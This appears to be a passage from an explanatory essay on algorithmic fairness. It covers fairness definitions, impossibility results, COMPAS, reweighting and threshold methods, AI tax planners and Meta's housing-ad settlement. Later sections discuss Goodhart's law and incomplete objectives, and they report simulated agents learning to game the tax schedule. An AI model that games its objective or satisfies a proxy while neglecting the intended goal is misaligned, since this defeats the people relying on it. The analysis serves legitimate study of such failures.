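Here *x* and *x′* are the facts about two people, *h* gives each of them a score, *D* is the distance between the scores, and *d* measures how different the two people are. The constant *λ* limits how fast scores may change as people become less alike. If *λ* is 1 and *d* is 0.1 for two claimants, their scores may differ by at most 0.1.

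The difficulty lies in choosing *d*, the measure of how different two people are. A northerner and a southerner with the same mark on the electricians' test are alike if *d* compares test marks, but far apart if it compares undeveloped talent. Dwork and colleagues suggested using the best approximation "as agreed upon by society", but Jacobs and Wallach object that this wording hides how hard it would be to reach such an agreement.

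Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and two colleagues proposed in 2017, compares a person with an imagined version of the same person. For someone with facts *x* in group *a*, and for any other group *b*, it requires

P(flagged if in *a*, given *x* and *a*) = P(flagged if in *b*, given *x* and *a*)

To test for counterfactual fairness, we imagine that a person had belonged to a different group from the start, which also changes everything that group membership causes. Kusner and Loftus give the example of an algorithm that grants work visas. They assume that an applicant's country influences their religion but not their type of work. An algorithm that used only the type of work would then be counterfactually fair with respect to religion.

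Someone has to draw up the causal model first, and data alone usually cannot show which model is right, because several can fit the same records. The definition is also very strict because, as Bian and You note, it treats every causal effect of the trait on the prediction as illegitimate. A programme that offered disabled people more home care because their disability gave them greater needs would fail it.

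### Why the measures conflict

The city's system had equal error rates but unequal precision. Better engineering could not have equalised both, short of perfect prediction, because the measures are algebraically related.

In a group of *N* people, the base rate *p* is the share who truly have the property. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the property whom the system misses. PPV is the positive predictive value, also called precision, and FPR is the false positive rate.

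The system correctly flags *pN* × (1 − FNR) people. These make up a share PPV of all its flags, so for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not have the property gives

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate, only the term with *p* can differ between them. Here are two groups of 1,000 with base rates of 50% and 20%. Both have a precision of 70% and a miss rate of 30%.

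| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the property | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (30% missed) | 350 | 140 |
| All flagged (70% of flags correct) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Do not have the property | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

An innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of the other group, even though flags are equally reliable in both groups and the system misses the same proportion of real cases in each.

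Officials can close that gap only by creating another. To lower group A's false positive rate to 7.5% while keeping precision at 70%, the system would have to miss 82.5% of the real cases there. Alternatively, officials can give up equal precision. One crude method that always works is to wrongly flag more people in group B, in this case another 180. Group B's false positive rate rises to 30% and its precision falls to 37%, while nobody in group A is better off. Less crude methods also involve a trade-off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50% and 30%, in which separate thresholds for the two groups equalise the error rates. Precision for the group with the lower base rate falls from 68.5% to 53.9%, and overall accuracy falls from 75.1% to 72.9%.

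This identity comes from Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a parallel result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) for scores that have not yet been turned into yes-or-no decisions. They considered three conditions. Calibration within groups means, for example, that in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the property. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the property get the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class is the same condition for people who do not have the property.

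The conflict takes only a few lines to show. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*. Suppose that balance also holds, so that in both groups people with the property average *s* and people without it average *t*. Then

*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *t* = *p*, or equivalently *t* = *p* × (1 − *s* + *t*)

Two different values of *p* can satisfy this only if 1 − *s* + *t* is zero, which makes *t* zero and *s* one. Everyone with the property then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction. So the three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores came about, so it applies to a panel of human experts as much as to a computer.

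Researchers are still working out how widely these results apply. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends them from particular combinations of measures to any finite checklist. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), however, shows that the conflict need not arise when a model predicts an amount instead of a yes or no. It constructs an imperfect predictor that is both calibrated and balanced even though the groups' average outcomes differ, and gives conditions under which the impossibility still holds.

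### The COMPAS dispute

The identity explains how both sides could be right about COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. ProPublica complained that Black and white defendants had unequal false positive rates. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied by comparing precision, and found that similar proportions of the Black and white defendants labelled high-risk did reoffend.

Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With these base rates, the identity implies a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, even if precision and miss rates are equal. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS missed a smaller proportion of Black reoffenders than white ones. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate, with precision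 at the 59% COMPAS had for white defendants, would have meant missing around 70% of Black reoffenders.

This shows that no imperfect tool could have satisfied both Northpointe and its critics, but it doesn't settle which side was measuring the right thing. Chouldechova considered what would happen if a high-risk label added a fixed term to a sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence length between the groups would be that term multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the rates in the table above and a term of 12 months, those in group A would serve 2.7 months longer on average. Differences in age, sex, earlier offences and the severity of the charge don't explain the whole gap in Broward County. After Chouldechova adjusted for them, the odds of a wrong high-risk label were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants.

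Both sides also relied on a proxy, because COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. Suppose that 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and that police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded base rates are then 30% and 20%, and the conflict between measures comes entirely from policing. The records also treat anyone who reoffends without being arrested as someone the tool should not have flagged, so false positive rates that are equal in the records may be unequal in reality.

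Adjusting the records to match the base rates does not solve this. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data in this way. The usual measures then showed parity, but the team still found a disparity of about 10% using data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications.

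### Settling for nearly equal

Few officials insist on exact equality, and the conflict is less severe when approximate equality is enough. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that scores can approximately satisfy all three conditions only if base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, reply that nobody had worked out how much accepting approximate equality helps, and that it often helps a lot. They suggest that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false positive rates may be acceptable, depending on the use.

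The identity supports them when base rates differ moderately. If two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%, precision of 72% and 68%, and miss rates of 32% and 28%, their false positive rates are 26.4% and 22.6%. Precision, miss rates and false positive rates then each differ by no more than four points. If the base rates are 50% and 20%, with the same precision and miss rates, the false positive rates differ by 18 points.

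A model with those figures may not exist for a given dataset, even if the arithmetic allows it. But Bell and colleagues report finding models that came close to equality on several measures at once in five real datasets. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) presents a method that adjusts a model's outputs to keep violations of three conflicting fairness criteria small, with little loss of performance.

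Bell and colleagues also found that tight limits on capacity, such as a small number of loans or interviews, can make near-equality easier to reach. But a small gap in percentage points can still be a large relative difference. Suppose the system in the table flags only 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, still with a precision of 70%. It wrongly flags 15 of the 500 innocent people in group A and 6 of the 800 in group B, which gives false positive rates of 3% and 0.75%. The gap of 2.25 points is well within a five-point limit, yet an innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one of group B. Officials who set a tolerance in percentage points should also look at the ratio.

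### Asking who bears which error

When the measures conflict, it is most useful to ask what a flag does to a person and who is harmed when it is wrong. A wrongful benefit check falls on someone who was paid correctly, so false positives should come first. In the hospital programme, a flag brings nurses and appointments, so the main concern should be the sick patients the software misses. Bell and colleagues likewise recommend comparing miss rates when a system gives help.

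The answer therefore depends on how the software is used. A score that predicts reoffending can be used to lengthen a sentence or to direct someone to support, and Chouldechova's analysis of penalties covers only the first use. A court that approved the tool for one purpose would have to reassess it before using it for the other.

Precision matters most to whoever acts on the flag. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, if the same score means different things in different groups, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with that score differently depending on their group. Unequal precision can therefore lead investigators to reintroduce, through their own judgement, the unequal treatment that officials removed from the model. Where the records are in doubt, as with past hiring decisions, statistical parity at least does not depend on them.

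The choice between the false positive rate and the false positive share depends on whom the city wants to answer. The rate matters to an honest claimant because it measures their chance of being wrongly flagged, while the share matters to an association that speaks for a whole group.

Sometimes two measures are compatible, and officials should use both. Bell and colleagues describe a school that predicts which pupils will fail ninth grade and offers them tutoring. The school might want to select equal numbers of privileged and underprivileged pupils, and to miss the same proportion of pupils who need help in each group. Reporting only one measure would hide a failure on the other.

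Any of these measures can also be too noisy to use. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that audits of small groups raise false alarms and that fixed thresholds miss real disparities in larger groups. Suppose the true false positive rate is 10%. In a group of 5,000 correctly paid claimants, the measured rate will usually fall between 9% and 11%. In a group of 50, it could be anywhere from 2% to 18%, so whether the gap stayed within a two-point limit would depend mostly on chance. For a group that small, officials would do better to combine several years of data or read the individual files.

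## Turning the measure into something a machine optimises

A fairness measure changes no decisions until engineers build it into the system. They commonly do this by reweighting the past cases, limiting the gap between groups, adding a penalty for the gap, or giving each group its own threshold. All four methods involve a judgement about how much equality is worth, and engineers can make that judgement in parts of the system that few outsiders would examine.

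### Reweighting past cases

A model that learns from past hiring decisions will tend to repeat them. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a way to leave the records as they are and change how much each one counts in training. For someone in group *a* with outcome *y*, the weight is

*w*(*a*, *y*) = *P*(*a*) × *P*(*y*) / *P*(*a*, *y*)

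The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it is in the records. In the paper's example, five men and five women apply for jobs, and employers hire four of the men and two of the women.

| | People | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, hired | 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 3 |
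| Men, rejected | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Women, hired | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 2 |

In the weighted data, three out of five men and three out of five women get jobs, so sex no longer predicts hiring. The overall hiring rate is still 60%, so women can gain jobs only if men lose them. Kamiran and Calders deliberately kept the rate fixed because they had limited resources in mind, such as loans and university places. The method also removes the whole difference between the groups. That makes sense if employers were prejudiced, but less sense if the groups really differ in whatever the model predicts.

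Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested reweighting on groups that do differ. They simulated 3,000 datasets with accurate records. The minority made up a fifth of the population, and 13.5% of it had the condition to be predicted, compared with 10% of the majority. Reweighting cut the gap in miss rates from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1. But about three-quarters of that reduction came from missing more cases in the minority, whose miss rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. That part is levelling down, because missing more cases in the minority did nothing for the majority.

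By their figures, a population of 10,000 would have about 16 more missed cases in the minority and 17 fewer in the majority. Overall accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a point, so anyone who checked only accuracy and the gap would have seen an improvement with no drawback. Ionescu and colleagues add that reweighting may correct an injustice if the records undercount a group's cases, as can happen with postpartum depression when doctors screen some women less often.

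An outsider would have to look for this judgement in the training script. In AIF360, a widely used fairness toolkit, developers must name the "privileged" and "unprivileged" groups before the reweighting code will run. The finished model does not contain the weights this code produces. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) searched the online documentation of 20 methods for reducing bias. For three of them, including AIF360's reweighting, they could not find which notion of fairness the method was meant to achieve.

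### Setting a limit or a price

Engineers can also leave the records alone and change the objective, either with a limit like the city's two points or with a penalty. With a penalty, the system minimises

errors + *λ* × gap

where *λ* is an exchange rate, the number of extra errors the city would accept to narrow the gap by one point.

Suppose engineers can build three models for the invented city's 2,000 housing-benefit checks. Each model's score is the number of overpayments it finds minus *λ* times the gap in false positive rates between younger and older claimants.

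| Model | Overpayments found | Gap | Score if *λ* = 5 | Score if *λ* = 20 | Score if *λ* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,290 | 5 points | 1,265 | 1,190 | 1,090 |
| B | 1,260 | 2 points | 1,250 | 1,220 | 1,180 |
| C | 1,200 | 0 points | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

Model B scores highest when *λ* is between 10 and 30. The officials' two-point limit also selects model B, so they are acting as if one point of equality were worth between 10 and 30 overpayments. If the average overpayment is €2,500, a penalty of €50,000 per point corresponds to a *λ* of 20.

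The law sometimes requires equal treatment however much accuracy is lost. Kamiran and Calders cite a 2011 ruling by the European Court of Justice that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, even though male drivers have more accidents. This amounts to a limit of zero on the difference between what men and women are charged.

*λ* expresses how much accuracy the city is willing to give up for each point of equality, but the data determine how much it has to give up. Kamiran and Calders calculated this for a model that reproduces past decisions perfectly. If the two groups are the same size, narrowing the difference in hiring rates by one point lowers accuracy by half a point. Closing the 40-point gap among their ten applicants therefore means changing two of the ten decisions. If one group is only a fifth of the applicants, each point lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, or by 0.32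 if the number of people hired has to stay the same. Accuracy here means agreement with the records, so if the records reflect prejudice, part of the measured drop is not a real loss.

Software often supplies the numbers for limits and penalties by default. Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit, has a method that trains several models and picks the one with the lowest weighted sum of errors and unfairness. By default, each has a weight of 0.5. This is equivalent to a *λ* of 1, so a one-point gap counts as much as a one-point rise in the error rate. If the developer keeps the default, the number never appears in the city's own code. Another tool has a default fairness measure. *Constraints*, a page of socialfoundations' documentation, lists four options, and developers who don't select one get equal true and false positive rates.

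The limit in the code may also differ from the gap in the results. Another Fairlearn method has a setting called *eps*, described in the documentation as the allowed violation of the fairness constraint. However, the actual violation is only guaranteed to be at most twice *eps* plus an allowance for an imperfect search. If *eps* is two points, the gap could be four points or more. According to the documentation, the setting's role changed in version 0.5.0, so an outsider would also need to know which version the city used.

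Whoever writes the code also chooses between a difference and a ratio. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) recommend the ratio unless there is a reason in the application to use the difference.

### Separate thresholds for each group

The simplest method is to flag younger claimants above one score and older claimants above another, without changing the records or the model. Kamiran and Calders found that this loses less accuracy than changing decisions at random within each group, because it changes decisions on borderline cases, where the model is least certain.

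A threshold reflects a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, so using two thresholds implies two different judgements. Suppose the city flags older claimants when their risk is above one in five and younger claimants when it is above one in three. The city is then treating a missed overpayment as four times as bad as a wrongful check on an older person, but only twice as bad as one on a younger person. If missed overpayments matter equally in both groups, a wrongful check on a younger claimant counts twice as much as one on an older claimant. Officials could defend this weighting because younger people already face far more checks, but they should be aware that they are applying it.

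This judgement is easier for an outsider to find than the others. The thresholds are two numbers in the step that turns scores into decisions, and anyone with a list of scores and decisions could work them out without seeing the code.

This visibility also makes thresholds legally risky. Kamiran and Calders avoided group-specific thresholds because these use a person's group in the decision itself, which could expose an organisation to claims of reverse discrimination. They preferred methods such as reweighting, which need the group only during training. But the two approaches can have the same effect. Ionescu and colleagues point out that in logistic regression, a standard type of model, reweighting moves all of a group's scores up or down by a fixed amount on the log-odds scale, provided the model includes group membership and has plenty of data. In their simulation, this was equivalent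 to raising the minority's threshold from 50% to about 56% and lowering the majority's to about 48%. A lawyer who would object to those thresholds might not notice the same policy when it is implemented through training weights.

Officials also need to look beyond the groups named in the code. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, worked out the best decision rules under various fairness constraints and found cases where a constraint meant to improve fairness made some subgroups significantly worse off.

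### Equality as the thing maximised

All these methods add an equality goal to a system whose main job is something else. A system that sets taxes can pursue equality more directly. The best-known attempt, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), simulates a small economy in which four workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses for coins. The least skilled worker earns 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled 22.2. Each worker is a neural network that learns by trial and error to get more money for less effort. Another network, the planner, sets tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax periods, and the revenue is shared equally among the workers. The planner also learns by trial and error, while the workers adapt to its taxes.

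The planner's objective was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the workers' total income. Equality is based on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income. For *N* people,

equality = 1 − Gini × *N* / (*N* − 1)

which runs from 0, when one person has everything, to 1. Multiplying this by total income and simplifying gives

equality × productivity = total income − (sum of the gaps between every pair of people) / (*N* − 1)

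So the objective is total income minus a penalty on the gaps between people's incomes, and the weight on those gaps is already fixed. With three people, the penalty is half the sum of the gaps. Suppose one tax system gives three people incomes of 10, 20 and 60. The total is 90 and the gaps are 10, 40 and 50, so the score is 90 − 100/2 = 40. Another system gives them 12, 15 and 23, which scores 50 − 22/2 = 39. Maximising the product means choosing the first system. A rule that favours the worst-off would choose the second, because its poorest person has 12 instead of 10.

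With three people, the formula reduces to twice the poorest income plus the middle income. The richest person's income drops out, which few people would guess from the phrase "equality times productivity". The score would still be 40 if that person had 600 instead of 60. With four people, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. The planner therefore gains from the top earner only through the taxes that person pays and the trade they bring to others.

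Zheng and colleagues compared their planner with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It sets the tax rate at income *z* as

*τ*(*z*) = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *α* × *e*)

Here *G* is how much weight society gives to money in the hands of people earning more than *z*, *α* depends on how incomes are distributed, and *e* is how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. If *α* is 2 and *e* is 0.25, the rate is 67% when *G* is 0 and 50% when *G* is 0.5. Economists therefore put an explicit number on this value judgement long before the AI planner.

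The planner's score was 16% higher than that of the Saez formula. Equality was 47% higher and productivity 11% lower than in an economy without taxes. But the comparison with the Saez formula favoured the planner, because the researchers had not set up the formula to maximise the product. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) published a revised study under the same main title. Their 2021 preprint describes a fairer test, which used the version of the Saez formula that scored best on each objective. The planner's advantage was then 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. When the objective was instead the sum of the workers' wellbeing, with more weight given to those on low incomes, the advantage was 8% with four workers and 2% with ten.

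The choice of objective affected which conventional tax system scored higher. The Saez formula always did better than a simplified US federal income tax on weighted wellbeing, but often did worse on equality times productivity.

The simulated workers also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. This reduces their total tax when higher income is taxed at a lower rate. If the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins and 10% above that, someone who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 100 coins in tax, while someone who earns 200 and then nothing pays 60. The planner outperformed the alternatives despite this avoidance.

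Zheng and colleagues also tested one of the learned tax schedules on people recruited online, who played a simplified version of the game, without trading, for real money. The schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality multiplied by productivity, and better on a measure that gave more weight to players with less money. Players sometimes trapped each other in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. The researchers did not endorse the schedule for any real economy.

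### Tax planners built on language models

Researchers have since replaced some of these networks with language models. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates up to 100 workers with incomes and occupations based on American census data. A small language model plays each worker from a written persona, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. Another copy of the model acts as the planner. It uses the results of earlier tax schedules to propose changes to the seven federal tax brackets, aiming to maximise the workers' total wellbeing, with each worker weighted by 1 divided by income.

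The abstract reports that the language model's tax schedule improved on Saez taxes, but in the detailed results a tuned Saez schedule did better. The tuned schedule raised welfare by 114% relative to the existing American brackets, while the language model's schedule raised it by 93%. However, the researchers found the tuned schedule by searching around the language model's solution.

This system's objective is also harder to interpret than the AI Economist's. In the seven-bracket experiment, the language model judged whether each persona would be satisfied with its taxes. Dissatisfaction lowered that worker's wellbeing, and a mismatch of one bracket was enough to halve it. The welfare formula is explicit, but the wellbeing it adds up depends partly on a language model's judgment of what entrepreneurs and teachers want.

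Other recent planners show how much the results depend on the measure being optimised. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language-model planner beat the Saez formula by raising equality without much loss of productivity. In *ADAGE* (2025), a planner raised the welfare of simulated households by getting them to work less. A government that wanted more output would count that as a failure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the original AI Economist's ranking of tax systems depends on the choice of welfare function, and on people not responding in ways that the simulation leaves out. For example, the simulated workers cannot emigrate or hide their income. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) applies the approach to several groups at once.

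### How much an explicit formula exposes

Officials have always traded equality against other aims, usually without saying at what rate. The best argument for a formula is that somebody has to write the rate down, and other people can then dispute it. In the invented city, for example, anyone can calculate from a table of the three models that, under the two-point limit, a point of equality is worth between 10 and 30 overpayments. A caseworker who quietly went easier on one group would leave no record of the rate.

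But a number in the code shows a trade-off only to people who can find and understand it. A developer who keeps a default of 0.5 leaves no written record of that choice. Even specialists can lose track. The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction*, a guide to one common method, warns that the trade-off between fairness and performance is not always transparent to the people using the method.

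An explicit objective can also produce decisions that nobody can explain. In the 2021 preprint, Zheng and colleagues admit that they cannot intuitively explain the tax schedules their planner learned. A taxpayer who asked why the rate was high in one bracket and low in the next could learn only that this combination had scored best. They also warn that someone could manipulate a future version of such a system to increase inequality and use its results to hide this.

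Officials should therefore publish the alternatives that the formula ruled out, as well as the formula itself. Councillors are unlikely to have a view on whether *λ* should be 20, but they can choose between finding 1,260 overpayments with a two-point gap and finding 1,200 with no gap. The minutes can then record the range of *λ* that their vote implies.

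## How optimisation can satisfy the measure and miss the goal

A council that votes for a two-point gap may get exactly that gap without the equality it wanted. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) discusses the general problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that once people aim at a measure, it stops being a reliable guide to what they wanted. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tended to break down once governments used them to steer the economy.

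The law covers several kinds of failure, and David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four of them in 2018. Regressional failures come from chance. If engineers train 50 models and keep the one with the smallest gap on last year's cases, they have chosen it partly for its luck, and its gap will probably be wider next year. Extremal failures happen when a system pushes a measure beyond the range in which it was useful. Showing a housing advert more often usually means more people see it, but eventually the extra showings all go to people who have already seen it.

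Causal failures happen when the measure and the goal have a common cause, so changing the measure does nothing for the goal. For example, cities with good schools in every district may have equal numbers of people from each district on training courses and in skilled jobs, but reserving course places for each district would equalise the course numbers without improving the schools. Adversarial failures involve somebody with other interests, such as a company that meets a regulator's target in whatever way costs it least. A measure can also fail because conditions change after launch, but that is a separate problem.

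Not every proxy fails. Maier and colleagues summarise recent mathematical work that treats a proxy as the goal plus an error. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, picking the options that score highest on the proxy keeps finding good ones. But when extreme errors are more common, the highest scores come mostly from error, so further optimisation stops helping and can even make things worse. The proofs cover only particular families of probability distributions.

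Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require writing the true goal as a formula. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a firm limit on how far they optimise. Officials who run a single benefit or advertising system can't write a formula for equal opportunity either, but they can interview claimants or count how many people saw an advert, and stop optimising when the results get worse.

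### Objectives that leave things out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about when an incomplete objective is certain to do harm. In its model, people care about several features of the world and prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The system's objective includes only some of these features, and the system keeps raising its score for as long as it can.

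The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The total value is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the objective includes only those two. The starting values below are invented, but the formulas are from the paper.

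| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Wellbeing | System's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The total rises at first, so early results would make the objective look well chosen. The total then falls below its starting point while the system's own score is still rising.

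If such a system settles down, it leaves every omitted feature at its lowest possible value. The main theorem is stronger: the system will eventually push total value down to any given level, however bad, if an omitted feature can fall far enough. This holds whichever features the designers included and whatever algorithm they used, when moving the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns, together with some technical conditions, guarantee that this last condition is met.

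Few real systems meet these assumptions. A benefits model does not control everything claimants care about, and engineers stop optimising at some point. A two-point limit also differs from a quantity to maximise, because once the gap is within the limit, reducing it further doesn't improve the system's score. But the limit constrains only the gap, so even limited optimisation can improve the score by worsening things that neither the limit nor the rest of the objective covers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates this to the economics of employment and contracts, where someone paid for measurable results may neglect what the employer really wanted.

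### The settlement over Meta's housing adverts

Housing adverts on Facebook are an unusually well-documented case. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Facebook's owner, Meta, under the Fair Housing Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the department objected that Meta let advertisers target people by protected traits and used such traits itself to find people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. It also objected to the software that decides which members of a targeted audience see an advert. Meta (2023) accepted that people's interests and activity could affect how adverts reach different groups, even when advertisers cannot select by age, gender or postcode.

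Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing, paid a penalty of $115,054 and promised to build a Variance Reduction System. The two sides announced numerical targets for the system in January 2023. If they had not agreed on any, the whole settlement would have lapsed. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined the settlement's terms and the system Meta built.

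The fairness measure compares two shares for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all adverts that Meta showed to the targeted audience in the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is its share of the showings, or impressions, of one particular advert. Then

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but men get 0.4 of the impressions and women get 0.6. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men. It calculates variance separately for sex, which it takes from users' profiles, and for race, which it estimates from surnames and home areas.

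The baseline counts past adverts, so people who use Facebook heavily have more influence on it. If an audience contained equal numbers of men and women but women had seen 60% of all adverts, a housing advert with 60% of its impressions going to women would have a variance of zero.

Meta had to keep variance within 10% for most housing adverts, and within 5% for a smaller proportion. "Coverage" is the settlement's term for the proportion within each limit. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the required and achieved coverage for May to August 2024.

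| Variance limit | Required, adverts with 300+ impressions | Achieved | Required, adverts with over 1,000 impressions | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The system meets these targets by changing bids. Whenever Meta has space for an advert, it holds an auction and ranks each advert by

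total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

Suppose a housing advert bids $2 for a user with a 3% chance of clicking, and has a quality score of 0.02. Its total value is 0.08, so it loses to a rival worth 0.09. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.5, the total value rises to 0.11 and the housing advert wins. The part of the system that chooses whether to raise or lower the bid receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance, but not the user's race or sex. It has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to reduce the variance. Advertisers don't see the adjustments or what they cost.

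Guidehouse, a consultancy, reviewed the results every four months. Meta proposed Guidehouse and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's coverage figures matched Meta's exactly, but it had calculated them from totals that Meta supplied for each advert. More detailed data was not available, so Guidehouse tested Meta's method on artificial data of its own. Imana and colleagues add that Guidehouse ran no test adverts and received no information about costs.

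The Justice Department had agreed to a review that covered only compliance with the targets, although Guidehouse could ask for more and a court could settle any dispute. The targets did not cover how many people saw an advert or what it cost to reach them. A court could enforce the measure without having to consider the goal. By contrast, when Meta settled a separate child-safety case with American states in August 2026, it accepted an auditor with "expansive access to information and resources", according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

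### What the terms allowed

The targets count impressions instead of people. Imana and colleagues imagine an advert for a flat that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Men and women then have equal shares of the impressions. If their eligible ratios are also equal, the variance is zero, even though only one woman has heard about the flat.

Every advert above the minimum size also counts equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Meta had to bring 81% of the larger adverts within the 10% limit for race, and the terms did not restrict which 19% it left out. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using about 33,000 political adverts, for which Meta publishes figures. Leaving out the largest 19% of adverts would exempt 78.9% of impressions, compared with 19% if the adverts were chosen at random. The estimate assumes that housing adverts vary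 in size about as much as political ones.

The terms also allowed Meta to equalise delivery by showing adverts to fewer people in the better-served group, with no gain for anyone else.

Meta could have done all of this without breaching the settlement, but nobody has shown that it repeated adverts to a handful of women or exempted its largest advertisers. Imana and colleagues present the exemption only as a hypothetical. They could, however, test whether the system reduced people's exposure to adverts.

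### What the test adverts showed

The researchers ran two copies of adverts for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They declared one copy as housing, which switched the system on, and left the other undeclared. They didn't use real housing adverts because leaving those undeclared would have broken Meta's rules. Each copy ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20. Each audience had 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The researchers tested each of the six adverts separately for race and sex, and repeated each test three times, which made 36 pairs.

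The system succeeded by the settlement's measure. Without it, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 race tests. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex needed less correction because it was below 5% in 15 of 18 tests even without the system.

But the system also reduced the number of people who saw an advert by 9.82% on average and raised the cost per person reached by 12.02%. Imana and colleagues attribute this to the system making impressions scarcer and therefore more expensive. The same advertising budget then buys fewer of them.

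A fall in total reach need not mean that the system has failed. If an advert used to reach 600 white people and 400 Black people and now reaches 450 of each, total reach is down by 10%, but 50 more Black people see it. Many people would accept that. A fall in every group's reach is more worrying. Imana and colleagues looked for this with the hair-product advert, which Meta's software tended to show to Black women. In four of six tests, the system reduced reach in both of the groups they compared. In another, far fewer people in one group saw the advert, without a corresponding gain in the other.

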